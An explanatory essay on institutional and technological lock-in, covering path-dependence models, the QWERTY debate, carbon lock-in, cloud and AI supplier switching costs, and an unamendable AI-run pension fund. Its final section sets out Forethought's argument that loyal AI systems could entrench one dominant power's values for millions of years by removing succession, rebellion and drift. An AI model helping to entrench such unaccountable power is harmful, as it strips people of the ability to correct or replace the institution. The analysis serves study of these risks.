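# Lock-in of institutions and technologies through AI: definitions, evidence and planning under uncertainty

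## What lock-in and deep uncertainty mean

Lock-in is an event or process that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society. Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, trace the idea to economists of the 1980s, chiefly Paul David and Brian Arthur, who argued that an inefficient technology could become an industry standard and remain one for a long time. Gregory Unruh applied it to fossil fuels in the early 2000s. More recently, researchers who study advanced AI have used the term much more broadly, asking whether AI could keep laws, rulers or moral values in place for thousands or even millions of years. AI systems, unlike human officials, need not age, die or hand over to successors with other ideas. People making decisions about this kind of lock-in face deep uncertainty, meaning they do not know or cannot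 agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

Suppose a government is considering handing its national pension fund to AI systems that would collect contributions, decide claims, invest the reserves and enforce the fund's charter. Nobody, including any later parliament, could amend that charter. Supporters like the plan because past governments have taken money from the reserves before elections. Opponents reply that the charter's drafters are bound to make mistakes, and that nobody could correct them later.

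Several things could lock in here. One is the fund's technology, because other agencies would build their payroll and tax software around its systems until replacing those systems cost more than living with their faults. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) describes this kind of lock-in as a choice that becomes better than any other just because everyone else has made it, as with English in American corporate and legal life. The fund could also lock in as an institution, and survive even if engineers replaced every computer in it. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) argues that in political life a small or accidental event can have large consequences, and a course of action, once begun, can be nearly irreversible.

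The charter also contains a view of what people owe each other, such as that each generation should get back what it paid in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "value lock-in" for values, principles or procedures so deeply entrenched that they resist change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) instead defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Citizens who learn what a fair pension is from the AI that pays it might all adopt one view and stop testing it. A country can have any of these kinds of lock-in without the others. For example, it might replace the software but keep the rule, or keep the fund and its name while the fund's purposes slowly change.

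### Path dependence

A process is path dependent if where it ends up depends on early events that could easily have gone otherwise. People often mistake other processes for path-dependent ones, because the past can affect every step of a process without affecting where it ends up. Page distinguishes "outcome dependence", in which what happens now depends on what happened before, from "equilibrium dependence", in which the long-run pattern depends on what happened before.

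Suppose that a country's pension policy is either generous or frugal, and that each year parliament keeps last year's policy with a probability of 90%. This year's policy then depends heavily on last year's. But a country that starts out generous has a 66% chance of being generous after five years and a 50.6% chance after twenty, practically the same as a country that starts out frugal. In contrast, suppose that an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls can settle anywhere between none and all, depending largely on the early draws. Even this model, the Pólya process, greatly simplifies history. As Page points out, the order of past draws makes no difference in it, only their tally, whereas historians usually care a great deal about order.

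*Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* likewise reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which early conditions continue to matter. Historians can often show that one event led to another, but Page warns that this establishes only outcome dependence. People who say that history matters usually mean that it affects the long run.

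*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes path dependence, which explains how past events shape a later course, from lock-in, which refers to the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse, such as sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with everyone else. Common law has a good deal of path dependence but rather little lock-in, because precedent biases later rulings towards early ones, but courts can and do overturn precedents.

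### Four definitions and three hard cases

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Discussing the last of these, dystopia, he says that key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Later writers have treated this phrase as a general definition of lock-in, though Ord may not have meant it as one.

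Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published two essays that define lock-in in terms of probability rather than ability. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if it is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) They worry most about "global value lock-in", which is far broader than the lock-in of one country's pension charter. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any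 of them will adopt values from outside it.

William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition the best available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. He makes "persistent path-dependence" his central concept and uses "lock-in" only as a simplification. He looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. On this account, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

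Formation Research, a small organisation that studies lock-in, wants a definition that lets researchers measure it. Its paper *What is lock-in?* defines a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, from one time to a much later time. The Great Wall of China meets this definition even though some of its bricks have moved.

Three cases pull these definitions apart.

| Definition | Rulers who could change course but never will | A reflective society that stays open to argument | A society stuck in boom and bust |
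|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to change | Misses it, if read literally | Leaves it out | Includes it |
| Much less uncertainty than before | Includes it | Includes it, along with rash decisions | Includes it |
| Persistent path-dependence | Includes it | Depends on whether other starting points lead to the same place | Includes it |
| Constant within error bounds | Includes it, but only in hindsight | Depends on the bounds | Depends on the bounds |

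Suppose the pension charter does have an amendment procedure: a council of five can change any clause by unanimous vote, and its members choose successors for their devotion to the charter. The council could change the charter at any time but never will. If lock-in requires change to be impossible, the charter is not locked in, yet MacAskill regards such cases as among the central ones the concept should cover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a slightly different objection to Ord's wording, which is that calling something impossible requires specifying for whom and which options they have. That is hard for an AI system designed to be averse to amendments, because it is unclear whether such a system is able to amend the charter.

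One could reply that Ord plainly meant to cover people who will not change course as well as people who cannot. According to the survey in *What is lock-in?*, his dystopias include a "desired" one, whose inhabitants mistakenly want the world they have. But if the definition covers both groups, "almost impossible to change" has to mean something like "almost certain not to change". That is a statement about probability, which makes Ord's definition the same as the rival one.

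Ord's wording works better for the reflective society. A country might reopen its pension rules every ten years, hear anyone who objects, and be willing to act on a good argument. After two centuries it would have heard most of the arguments, and the rules would be very unlikely to change. Few people would want to classify this country with the council of five. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does so, because it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind. MacAskill's conditions help only in part. They exclude the thoughtful country if any country that argued as openly would have arrived at the same rules, since the rules then do not depend on the path. But if open argument leads to different rules from different starting points, the country is again classified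 with the council.

*AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable in the face of some things and not others. This could be the basis for a fix, which is to list the routes by which a feature could still change. Only a good argument could change the thoughtful country's rule. The council's charter is flawed because even that could not change it.

In the boom-and-bust case, the fund swells and collapses every thirty years and nobody can stop it. Because the size of its reserves keeps changing, a test for constancy misses the lock-in unless the researcher sets the bounds wide enough to include the whole cycle. Bounds that wide may also include states that are not locked in. In a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, MacAskill gives the example of a pleasant, ordinary utopia that lasts for thousands of years. Described coarsely enough,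 it is a persisting state, but few people would call it locked in. Page had the same difficulty with equilibria and defined them by the long-run distribution of outcomes, because a stricter test would have ruled out cycles. Formation Research calls its definition an early one, open to criticism, and proposes to set the bounds separately for each study.

Its test also relies only on what has already happened, which I think is the more serious weakness for planning. The Great Wall has stood for a long time, but that does not show whether a determined government could have pulled it down. A government choosing a charter needs to know what would happen under future pressure.

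MacAskill's concept has drawbacks too. Because it depends on whether an effect changes the expected value of the future, two people with different values can agree on every fact and forecast about a charter and still disagree about whether it qualifies. MacAskill acknowledges that the concept is also imprecise, because nobody has fixed what counts as "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. MacAskill also reports that in drafts the word "lock-in" confused readers and risked making them underrate smaller changes of course. The definition by uncertainty seems the best of the four for stating what has happened to an institution, provided it comes with a list of the ways the institution could still change.

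The definitions also use very different timescales. Economists speak of lock-in when a poor standard lasts for decades. For Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a global value lock-in may eventually end, but it must last at least millions of years to count. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* contrasts lock-in that could plausibly last billions of years with "dynamism", in which things change over decades, centuries or millennia. An economist would consider a pension charter that lasted three hundred years an extraordinary case of lock-in, while Karnofsky would class it as dynamism.

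### Whose uncertainty, and how much

Uncertainty depends on what the observer knows. If a historian learns from an archive that a secret treaty settled the fund's fate thirty years ago, the historian becomes less uncertain, but the fund has not changed. A definition of lock-in therefore cannot depend on what particular people happen to know. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also do not want to rely on fully objective probabilities, so they use what they call a pseudo-objective probability. This is the forecast that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours, while still treating effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random.

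One can therefore be unsure whether something is stable. Suppose an official thinks the observer is equally likely to give the charter a 97% or a 1% chance of lasting. The official's own estimate is then 49%. A second official, who is certain that the observer would say 49%, has the same estimate. But the first official thinks the charter may well be locked in, while the second is sure it is not.

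Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on the fall in uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose four principles might govern the country's pensions in the long run: each generation gets back what it paid in, the poorest get the most, everyone gets the same, or there is no public pension. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. After the charter takes effect, the observer gives the charter's principle 97% and the others 1% each. The entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, roughly equivalent to 1.2 equally likely outcomes, down from four. If the observer instead gave the charter's principle 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy would be 1.36 bits, and whether to call that lock-in would be a matter of judgment, because lock-in has no sharp threshold.

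The figure depends, sometimes heavily, on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose that the charter's principle leaves the payout rate open, with 97 equally likely rates, while each rival principle would fix a single rate. If every rate counts as a separate outcome, the charter raises the entropy from 3.65 bits to 6.64, because it locks in the principle but leaves the rate uncertain. A claim of lock-in therefore has to specify which feature is locked in, and "the pension system is locked in" does not.

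### Good and bad lock-in

The calculation is the same whether the principle that got the 97% is the best of the four or the worst. If lock-in were bad by definition, people who disagree about what is good could not agree that anything had locked in, even when they agreed on all the facts. Some authors do use the word mainly for bad outcomes. Ord's phrase is "a bad set of futures", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* stresses that AI could preserve the flaws in today's values and hold back moral progress.

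Entrenchment is also what many people want from a constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention basic human rights as something worth securing for a very long time, and add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from locking in later. In the pension charter, a clause that forbids the fund to refuse claimants because of their religion would protect such a right. Another clause might define a household in a way that made sense to the drafters but excludes a tenth of the population a century later. The same enforcement protects both clauses, and nobody can reliably tell at the time of drafting which ones will turn out to be harmful.

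*What is lock-in?* describes a paradox of positive lock-in. A past society that fixed its values might have fixed slavery among them, and a later society may see some of our own convictions in the same light. The paper proposes entrenching only what keeps correction possible, such as a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as criticism and who must listen to it. Goldstein and colleagues ask whose perspective determines which outcomes are suboptimal.

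### Deep uncertainty

No hyper-informed observer exists, but the government still has to decide about its charter. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) describes it as one in which decision makers and stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how to describe the system, what probabilities to give the uncertainties, and how to value the alternative outcomes. For the pension fund, the parties may disagree about whether AI systems keep to a charter once circumstances change, how fast the population will age, and whether a secure pension is worth more than the freedom to change the rules.

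*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) gives a broader list of uncertainties, including uncertainty about which actions will be available, now and later. This is relevant to lock-in because an unamendable charter works by removing future actions.

Orthodox decision theory starts from a table with the possible actions as rows, the possible states of the world as columns, and a consequence in each cell. Each state is given a single probability and each consequence a single number for its value, and the best action is the one with the highest average value, weighted by the probabilities. Theorists have methods for handling missing probabilities. Helgeson mentions working with a set of probability distributions, choosing the action whose worst case is least bad, and choosing an action that does better than the others in every state, if there is one. Theorists have tried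 similar methods for missing values, but a worst-case rule is little help to a group that cannot agree which case is worst.

Eker and Kwakkel do not rank the parts of their definition, but for lock-in, disagreement over value seems the hardest. Suppose the choice is between the permanent charter and an ordinary law that any parliament can repeal. One party judges by the lowest pension that anyone receives, and so prefers the charter. The other judges by each generation's freedom to set its own terms, and so prefers the ordinary law. Each party's preference is the same whether the population ages slowly or fast, so even a perfect forecast would not bring them closer to agreement.

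Waiting for later generations to settle the matter is a limited remedy, because the charter would give them no power to act on their verdict. And if the AI that runs the fund has also taught them what a fair pension is, their approval would be weak evidence that the drafters chose well.

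## Economic models and histories of technologies that became hard to replace

Economists know more about how technologies lock in than about how institutions or values do. They have had a mathematical model of the process since the 1980s, and have argued for almost as long about whether history contains any good examples. The argument matters for AI because governments and firms are now choosing suppliers they may later find hard to leave.

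### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur studied a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. He had worked out the mathematics in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The adopters could be, for example, government agencies replacing old payroll software with one of two AI systems, A and B. Each agency chooses once, when its old software fails, and keeps whichever system is better for it at that moment. Other things being equal, the half of the agencies that mostly handle casework prefer A, and the half that mostly handle accounts prefer B.

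An agency gets a payoff of 10 from the system that suits it and 6 from the other, plus 0.5 for every agency that chose the same system earlier. This bonus might come from faults that earlier users found and the supplier fixed, or from the growing number of staff who already know the system. If *a* agencies already use A and *b* already use B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
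| Casework agency | 10 + 0.5*a* | 6 + 0.5*b* |
| Accounts agency | 6 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

An accounts agency therefore goes against its own taste and chooses A if

6 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*, that is, if *a* − *b* > 4 / 0.5 = 8.

An agency chooses the system it likes less once that system's lead exceeds the strength of the agency's preference divided by the gain per adopter. By the same calculation, casework agencies choose B once it leads by more than 8 adopters. Once either system leads by 9, every later agency chooses it, which increases the lead further.

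Which kind of agency comes next depends on whose software fails next, which nobody can predict. As long as neither system is more than 8 ahead, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If agencies keep arriving, the lead will eventually leave this range. Even if A is 8 behind, 17 casework agencies in a row would put it 9 ahead. The chance that the next 17 agencies all do casework is only 1 in 131,072, but the chance that no such run has occurred shrinks toward zero as more agencies arrive. The market usually tips long before such a run occurs, after 81 agencies on average.

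This process does not guarantee that the better system wins. If the accounts agencies' payoff from B, before any bonus, rises from 10 to 14, agencies get 2 more each, on average, when all of them use B than when all of them use A. The accounts agencies also keep choosing B until A's lead exceeds 16, while casework agencies still choose A only until B's lead exceeds 8. A coin-toss process that starts at zero reaches a lead of *u* before a deficit of *l* with probability *l* / (*u* + *l*). A needs a lead of 17 before it falls 9 behind, so it wins with probability 9/26, or about 35%, even though it is the worse system and every agency chooses what is best for itself.

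A late intervention has to be much larger than an early one. In the original example, when A first reaches a lead of 9, it offers accounts agencies only 0.5 more than B, and a small subsidy for B would bring them back. At a lead of 100, the difference is 46. Arthur warns that a government would find it hard to keep two such rivals in balance, because a small subsidy to the laggard achieves nothing and a large one can give it the whole market.

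The result also depends on payoffs that keep rising. Arthur notes that both technologies may survive if the gains from adoption run out. Ring frames and mules, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. Hydroelectric power gets costlier as it spreads, since builders use the best dam sites first. To keep the basic model simple, Arthur left out foresight about later adopters and owners who might promote a technology or set its price. His critics focused on these omissions.

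### Keyboards, reactors and fossil fuels

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington took over the manufacturing rights in 1873, but the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its inventors designed it for Remington's layout from the start. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn. Between 1895 and 1905, even the main producers of machines without typebars, which did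 not need QWERTY to prevent jams, began to offer it.

David also thought that the industry had settled on the "wrong system". He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout made up the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), later shortened for Reason magazine as *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines and 18 on QWERTY, and reported speed gains of 75% and 28% respectively. However, it compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held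 the patent on his layout. According to Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards for the US General Services Administration, Dvorak had also run the Navy experiment.

In Strong's own test, ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This refutes the ten-day figure. It is weaker evidence against lock-in, because Strong retrained people who already knew QWERTY, and switching should not be worthwhile for them if David is right about the mechanism. Liebowitz and Margolis add that few people have adopted Dvorak even on computers, where changing the layout costs almost nothing. But David emphasised the cost of retraining typists, not the cost of changing machines.

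Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that three of the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these figures, but Kay replies that a lead of that size should be enough to win in ordinary competition. He also doubts that the QWERTY layout was an accident. All the letters of "typewriter" are in the top row, which would happen in only about one random layout in 5,000, and he finds that Sholes came about as close to the best solution to the jamming problem as he could have in 1873. The layout stayed after jamming ceased to matter. The keyboard is therefore a good example of path dependence, though not of a serious mistake, since typists lose at most a few percent of their speed.

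The economist Robin Cowan studied a case with much higher stakes, nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. This gave light water a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Many regard it as the inferior technology, but nobody developed the alternatives to the same degree, so that judgment compares a mature technology with engineers' estimates of what its rivals could have become. Arthur's case for the steam car has the same weakness. He cites a 1970 NASA study's conclusion that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. But by then manufacturers had been improving petrol engines for seventy years, and no one can say how well steam engines would have done with the same development.

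Cowan also built a model in which trying a technology both improves it and teaches people how good it is. An agency that has used one AI supplier for ten years knows that supplier's faults well but has little idea whether another would be better. It may stay with its supplier partly because it lacks this knowledge, which it could gain by trying a second system.

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) extends the argument from single machines to what Unruh calls a techno-institutional complex, in which technologies and the public and private bodies around them reinforce each other. The petrol car, for example, depends on roads, service stations and the organisations that manage them. In 1885 the internal combustion engine looked like the least promising way to power a vehicle because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But its fuel was very cheap, and it later benefited from mass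 production.

Unruh argues that cost alone does not explain the dominance of fossil fuels. He cites a 1980 study by the UK Department of Energy, which found cost-effective ways to reduce the energy used per unit of national output by 20%. Ten years later, after the country had adopted these, a second study found ways to save another 20%. Economists who assume that markets work well reply that such savings must have costs that engineers overlook, and Unruh accepts that systematic research has not settled the matter. He offers a narrative without a formal model and describes carbon lock-in as persistent, not permanent. In a later review, *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues consider it especially prone to entrenchment because energy infrastructure is so expensive and lasts so long.

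Unruh's account fits the AI-run pension fund better than the keyboard story. Other agencies would adapt their software to the fund's systems, and they would also write procedures, train auditors and sign contracts around them. A rival supplier would then have to wait for all of these to change, and only a ministry or a parliament could make some of the changes.

### Liebowitz and Margolis on when lock-in is a mistake

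Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that people use "path dependence" for three claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when an agency picks one of two equally good AI systems and stays with it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better option that was, or still is, known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third claim implies a market failure, and that writers make it sound plausible by giving examples of the other two.

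Liebowitz and Margolis also criticize an example from Arthur's 1989 article in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. Technology B improves faster with use and is the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people have adopted it, but everyone chooses A because each person looks only at current payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who know the payoffs and expect more than thirty adopters will choose B from the start. That is one possible outcome, but if everyone expects everyone else to choose A, a person who chose B alone would get only 4, so they could all end up with A even though they know that B would be better.

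Their stronger reply is that somebody usually owns the technology. The owner of B can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money once the technology has become valuable. They calculate that, with 100 adopters expected, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on this and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B's owner can win the bidding. They see something like this in the history of video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market, which was still small, almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began to sell VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

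Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets to see how often participants stayed with an inferior product, and reported in 2009 that they found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, the main obstacle in the keyboard story was that typists had spent years learning a skill that switching would make useless, and participants in an experiment don't face that obstacle.

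Arthur's mathematical result still holds, because his critics dispute how often its assumptions are met, not what follows from them. Early events with lasting effects are common. But the critics have cast doubt on whether people often stay with a technology they know is worse when switching would pay for itself.

Liebowitz and Margolis do not count an unforeseeable mistake as inefficient. That test is reasonable for deciding whether the market is to blame, but it may be the wrong one for planning ahead. An agency that discovers after ten years that its AI system makes systematic errors is just as stuck if nobody could have foreseen them. With a technology as new as AI, unforeseen faults are probably the main thing to plan for. The remedy of ownership also has a drawback, because an owner who pays for early adoption expects to earn the money back from later customers and will earn more if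 those customers cannot easily leave.

### Cloud services, chips and AI suppliers

Most organisations that use AI do so through cloud services, renting computing power and storage in another company's data centres. The *Cloud services market investigation* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, took almost two years and ended on 31 July 2025. It recommended that the CMA consider special powers over the two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each had between 30% and 40% of UK cloud spending, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025), and total spending was £10.5 billion in 2024. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*.

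A low rate of switching could just mean that customers are content, but the CMA also found obstacles that would deter discontented customers from switching. These include incompatible interfaces, staff whose skills do not carry over, and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* compares these fees with each customer's total cloud spending, but acknowledges that this probably understates their effect, because they matter only for work that involves a lot of data. For example, a firm might spend £1 million a year on cloud services, including £100,000 on one large database that would cost £20,000 to move. The fee is 2% of the firm's total cloud spending but 20% of what it spends on the database.

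On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open the recommended cloud investigations for now. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) reports that the CMA held off because AWS and Microsoft had begun to reduce egress fees and make their services work better together, partly by extending the standards of the EU's Data Act to British customers. The Act's switching rules began to apply in September 2025 and, as adopted, ban switching charges from January 2027. Both companies now also waive the fee for UK customers who move only one service to another provider, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The companies' commitments are voluntary, and in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* the CMA reserves the right to return to binding measures.

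Free data transfers remove one cost of switching cloud providers, but not the need to retrain staff. Typewriter makers in the 1890s could change a keyboard cheaply, but this made little difference because typists had already learned QWERTY. A cloud customer whose engineers have spent ten years with one provider's tools is in a similar position. If hardly any more customers switch after the fees end, that would suggest either that skills and interfaces were the larger obstacle or that most customers never wanted to leave. A regulator could distinguish these explanations by asking customers who considered leaving why they stayed.

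The CMA has gone further with office software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the CMA to impose rules on how the company behaves. According to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, the CMA's concerns include barriers to switching, product bundling, and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Adshead (2026), in *The £1,100 lock-in*, reports on responses to the investigation that concerned customers as small as a parish council, as well as a public sector bill of £60 million.

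These findings are about software that public bodies already use, and they cover AI mainly as a future concern. According to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, the CMA regards the market for workplace AI tools as open at present but fears that it could close if other companies' tools do not work smoothly with Microsoft's products. An assistant needs access to an organisation's email, files and calendar to be of much use, so whoever controls that access can favour one assistant even if a rival's is better.

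Many AI developers have a comparable dependence on Nvidia's chips, which they program using CUDA, a platform that Nvidia introduced in 2007. Programs written directly for CUDA must be adapted to run on other companies' chips, and two decades of accumulated code and experience make Nvidia's chips more attractive to the next developer. This corresponds to the bonus that earlier adoptions add in Arthur's model. Some developers are less dependent than others. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and common programming tools such as PyTorch let researchers write much of their code without writing for CUDA directly. A company that spends billions on chips can afford to rewrite the rest, but a university laboratory may not be able to.

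The models themselves are much easier to replace. Many suppliers offer them through similar interfaces, in which a customer's program sends text and receives text back, so a developer can often try a competitor's model by changing a few lines of code and retesting. Prices have also fallen fast. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens of input with GPT-4 (a token is a word or part of one). In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for the same amount with GPT-4o mini, which did better than the original GPT-4 when people compared their answers side by side.

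Lock-in can occur even while prices fall. In Arthur's model, nobody leaves the winning technology because it keeps becoming better value. Lock-in depends on whether competitors improve at a similar pace, so that a customer who leaves gives up little. This seems to be true for plain text-in, text-out uses of AI. It is less clear for an AI system that has run an agency's payroll for years, with access to its records, a store of past decisions, and auditors who have learned to check its work. Replacing the model inside such a system might take an afternoon, but the agency would then have to establish that the new model handles thousands of unusual cases acceptably.

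### Decades or centuries

Arthur's model tracks the number of adopters but not time, and no third technology arrives. Adding a later technology that improves over time gives a rough idea of how long lock-in can last. If the bonus in the payroll example stops growing after 100 adopters, the established system is worth at most 10 + 50 = 60 to a new customer. A newcomer with no users must then be worth more than 60 by itself to win that customer. If the newest designs are worth 10 at the start and improve by 5% a year, they reach 60 in about 37 years. At 2% a year it takes about 90 years, and at 0.5% about 360.

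Compatibility shortens the wait. If the newcomer can use half of what has developed around the old system, it needs to be worth only 35 by itself, which takes 26 years at 5% a year. Rules on switching and interoperability work this way. But an incumbent that copies its rivals' improvements could last much longer than calculated here.

Most of the historical cases lasted decades. VHS won its market and then disappeared along with video recorders, and Windows replaced DOS, an operating system that people once cited as a typical case of lock-in. QWERTY has lasted about 150 years and outlived the typewriter, but its survival is weak evidence of lock-in because nobody gains much by replacing it. If 1% of cloud customers left their provider each year, half would be gone after 69 years, assuming the providers themselves survived.

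A technology could still last for many centuries, but increasing returns alone would be unlikely to make it do so. Users stay with a dominant technology because switching isn't worthwhile, and a large enough improvement in a rival would change that. The technology would last much longer only if its rivals hardly improved or if someone had the power to keep better ones out, and Arthur's model includes no one with that power.

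## The argument that AI-run institutions could last for millions of years

A government, unlike anyone in Arthur's model, can keep better technologies out. An AI-run institution, one in which AI systems do the essential work and enforce the rules, might keep them out almost indefinitely. In their Forethought essay *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

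The argument has four premises. First, an institution could store a detailed record of its values without losing any of it. Second, it could build AI systems that pursue those values. Third, it could prevent value drift, the gradual and unintended change in these systems' goals. Fourth, if it began with overwhelming economic and military power, it could survive anything that might disrupt it.

Under the unamendable pension charter, each generation gets back what it paid in, but the written text cannot settle cases that its drafters never imagined, such as how to credit people who work for two hundred years. The drafters could, however, spend months discussing unusual cases with an AI system, and the fund could keep a copy of that system to consult later. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Other AI systems would then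 collect contributions and pay claims as the stored system directed.

A pension fund has no army, however, so it would last only as long as the state that protects it. The claim about millions of years therefore holds only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

### Why past governments did not last

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address this by asking what ended past governments and whether the same causes would still operate once AGI exists.

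One cause is invasion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because it would have no foreign rivals. The essay claims only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. AI would not create one by itself.

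Ageing is another cause, because new leaders and new generations of voters may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not age or die, and medicine might also end ageing in humans. The size of this effect is uncertain. The essay cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons long before they would die of old age.

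New technologies have changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think they could stop much earlier if one group were already dominant, since no invention is likely to help a powerless faction enough to overcome a group with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems.

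The last cause is rebellion. Coups usually need soldiers or security forces to join in or stand aside, but a government whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would not depend on people who might do either. Rebels without inside help would face a state far stronger than themselves.

AI would thus directly affect succession and coups. Its effect on invasion and new technology would be less direct, because it depends on one power already dominating the world.

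### Copying values without loss

The first premise, about storage, is the easiest to check. Suppose that the pension fund keeps several copies of its charter, and that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, independently of the others. Once a year the fund compares the copies and replaces any that differ from the majority. With five copies, the charter is lost only if at least three go wrong in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about

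10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The chance that four or five fail together adds almost nothing. More copies reduce the risk very quickly:

| Copies | Chance of losing the charter in one year | Chance of losing it within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.04% |
| 21 | 3 in 100 million billion | 3 in 100 billion |

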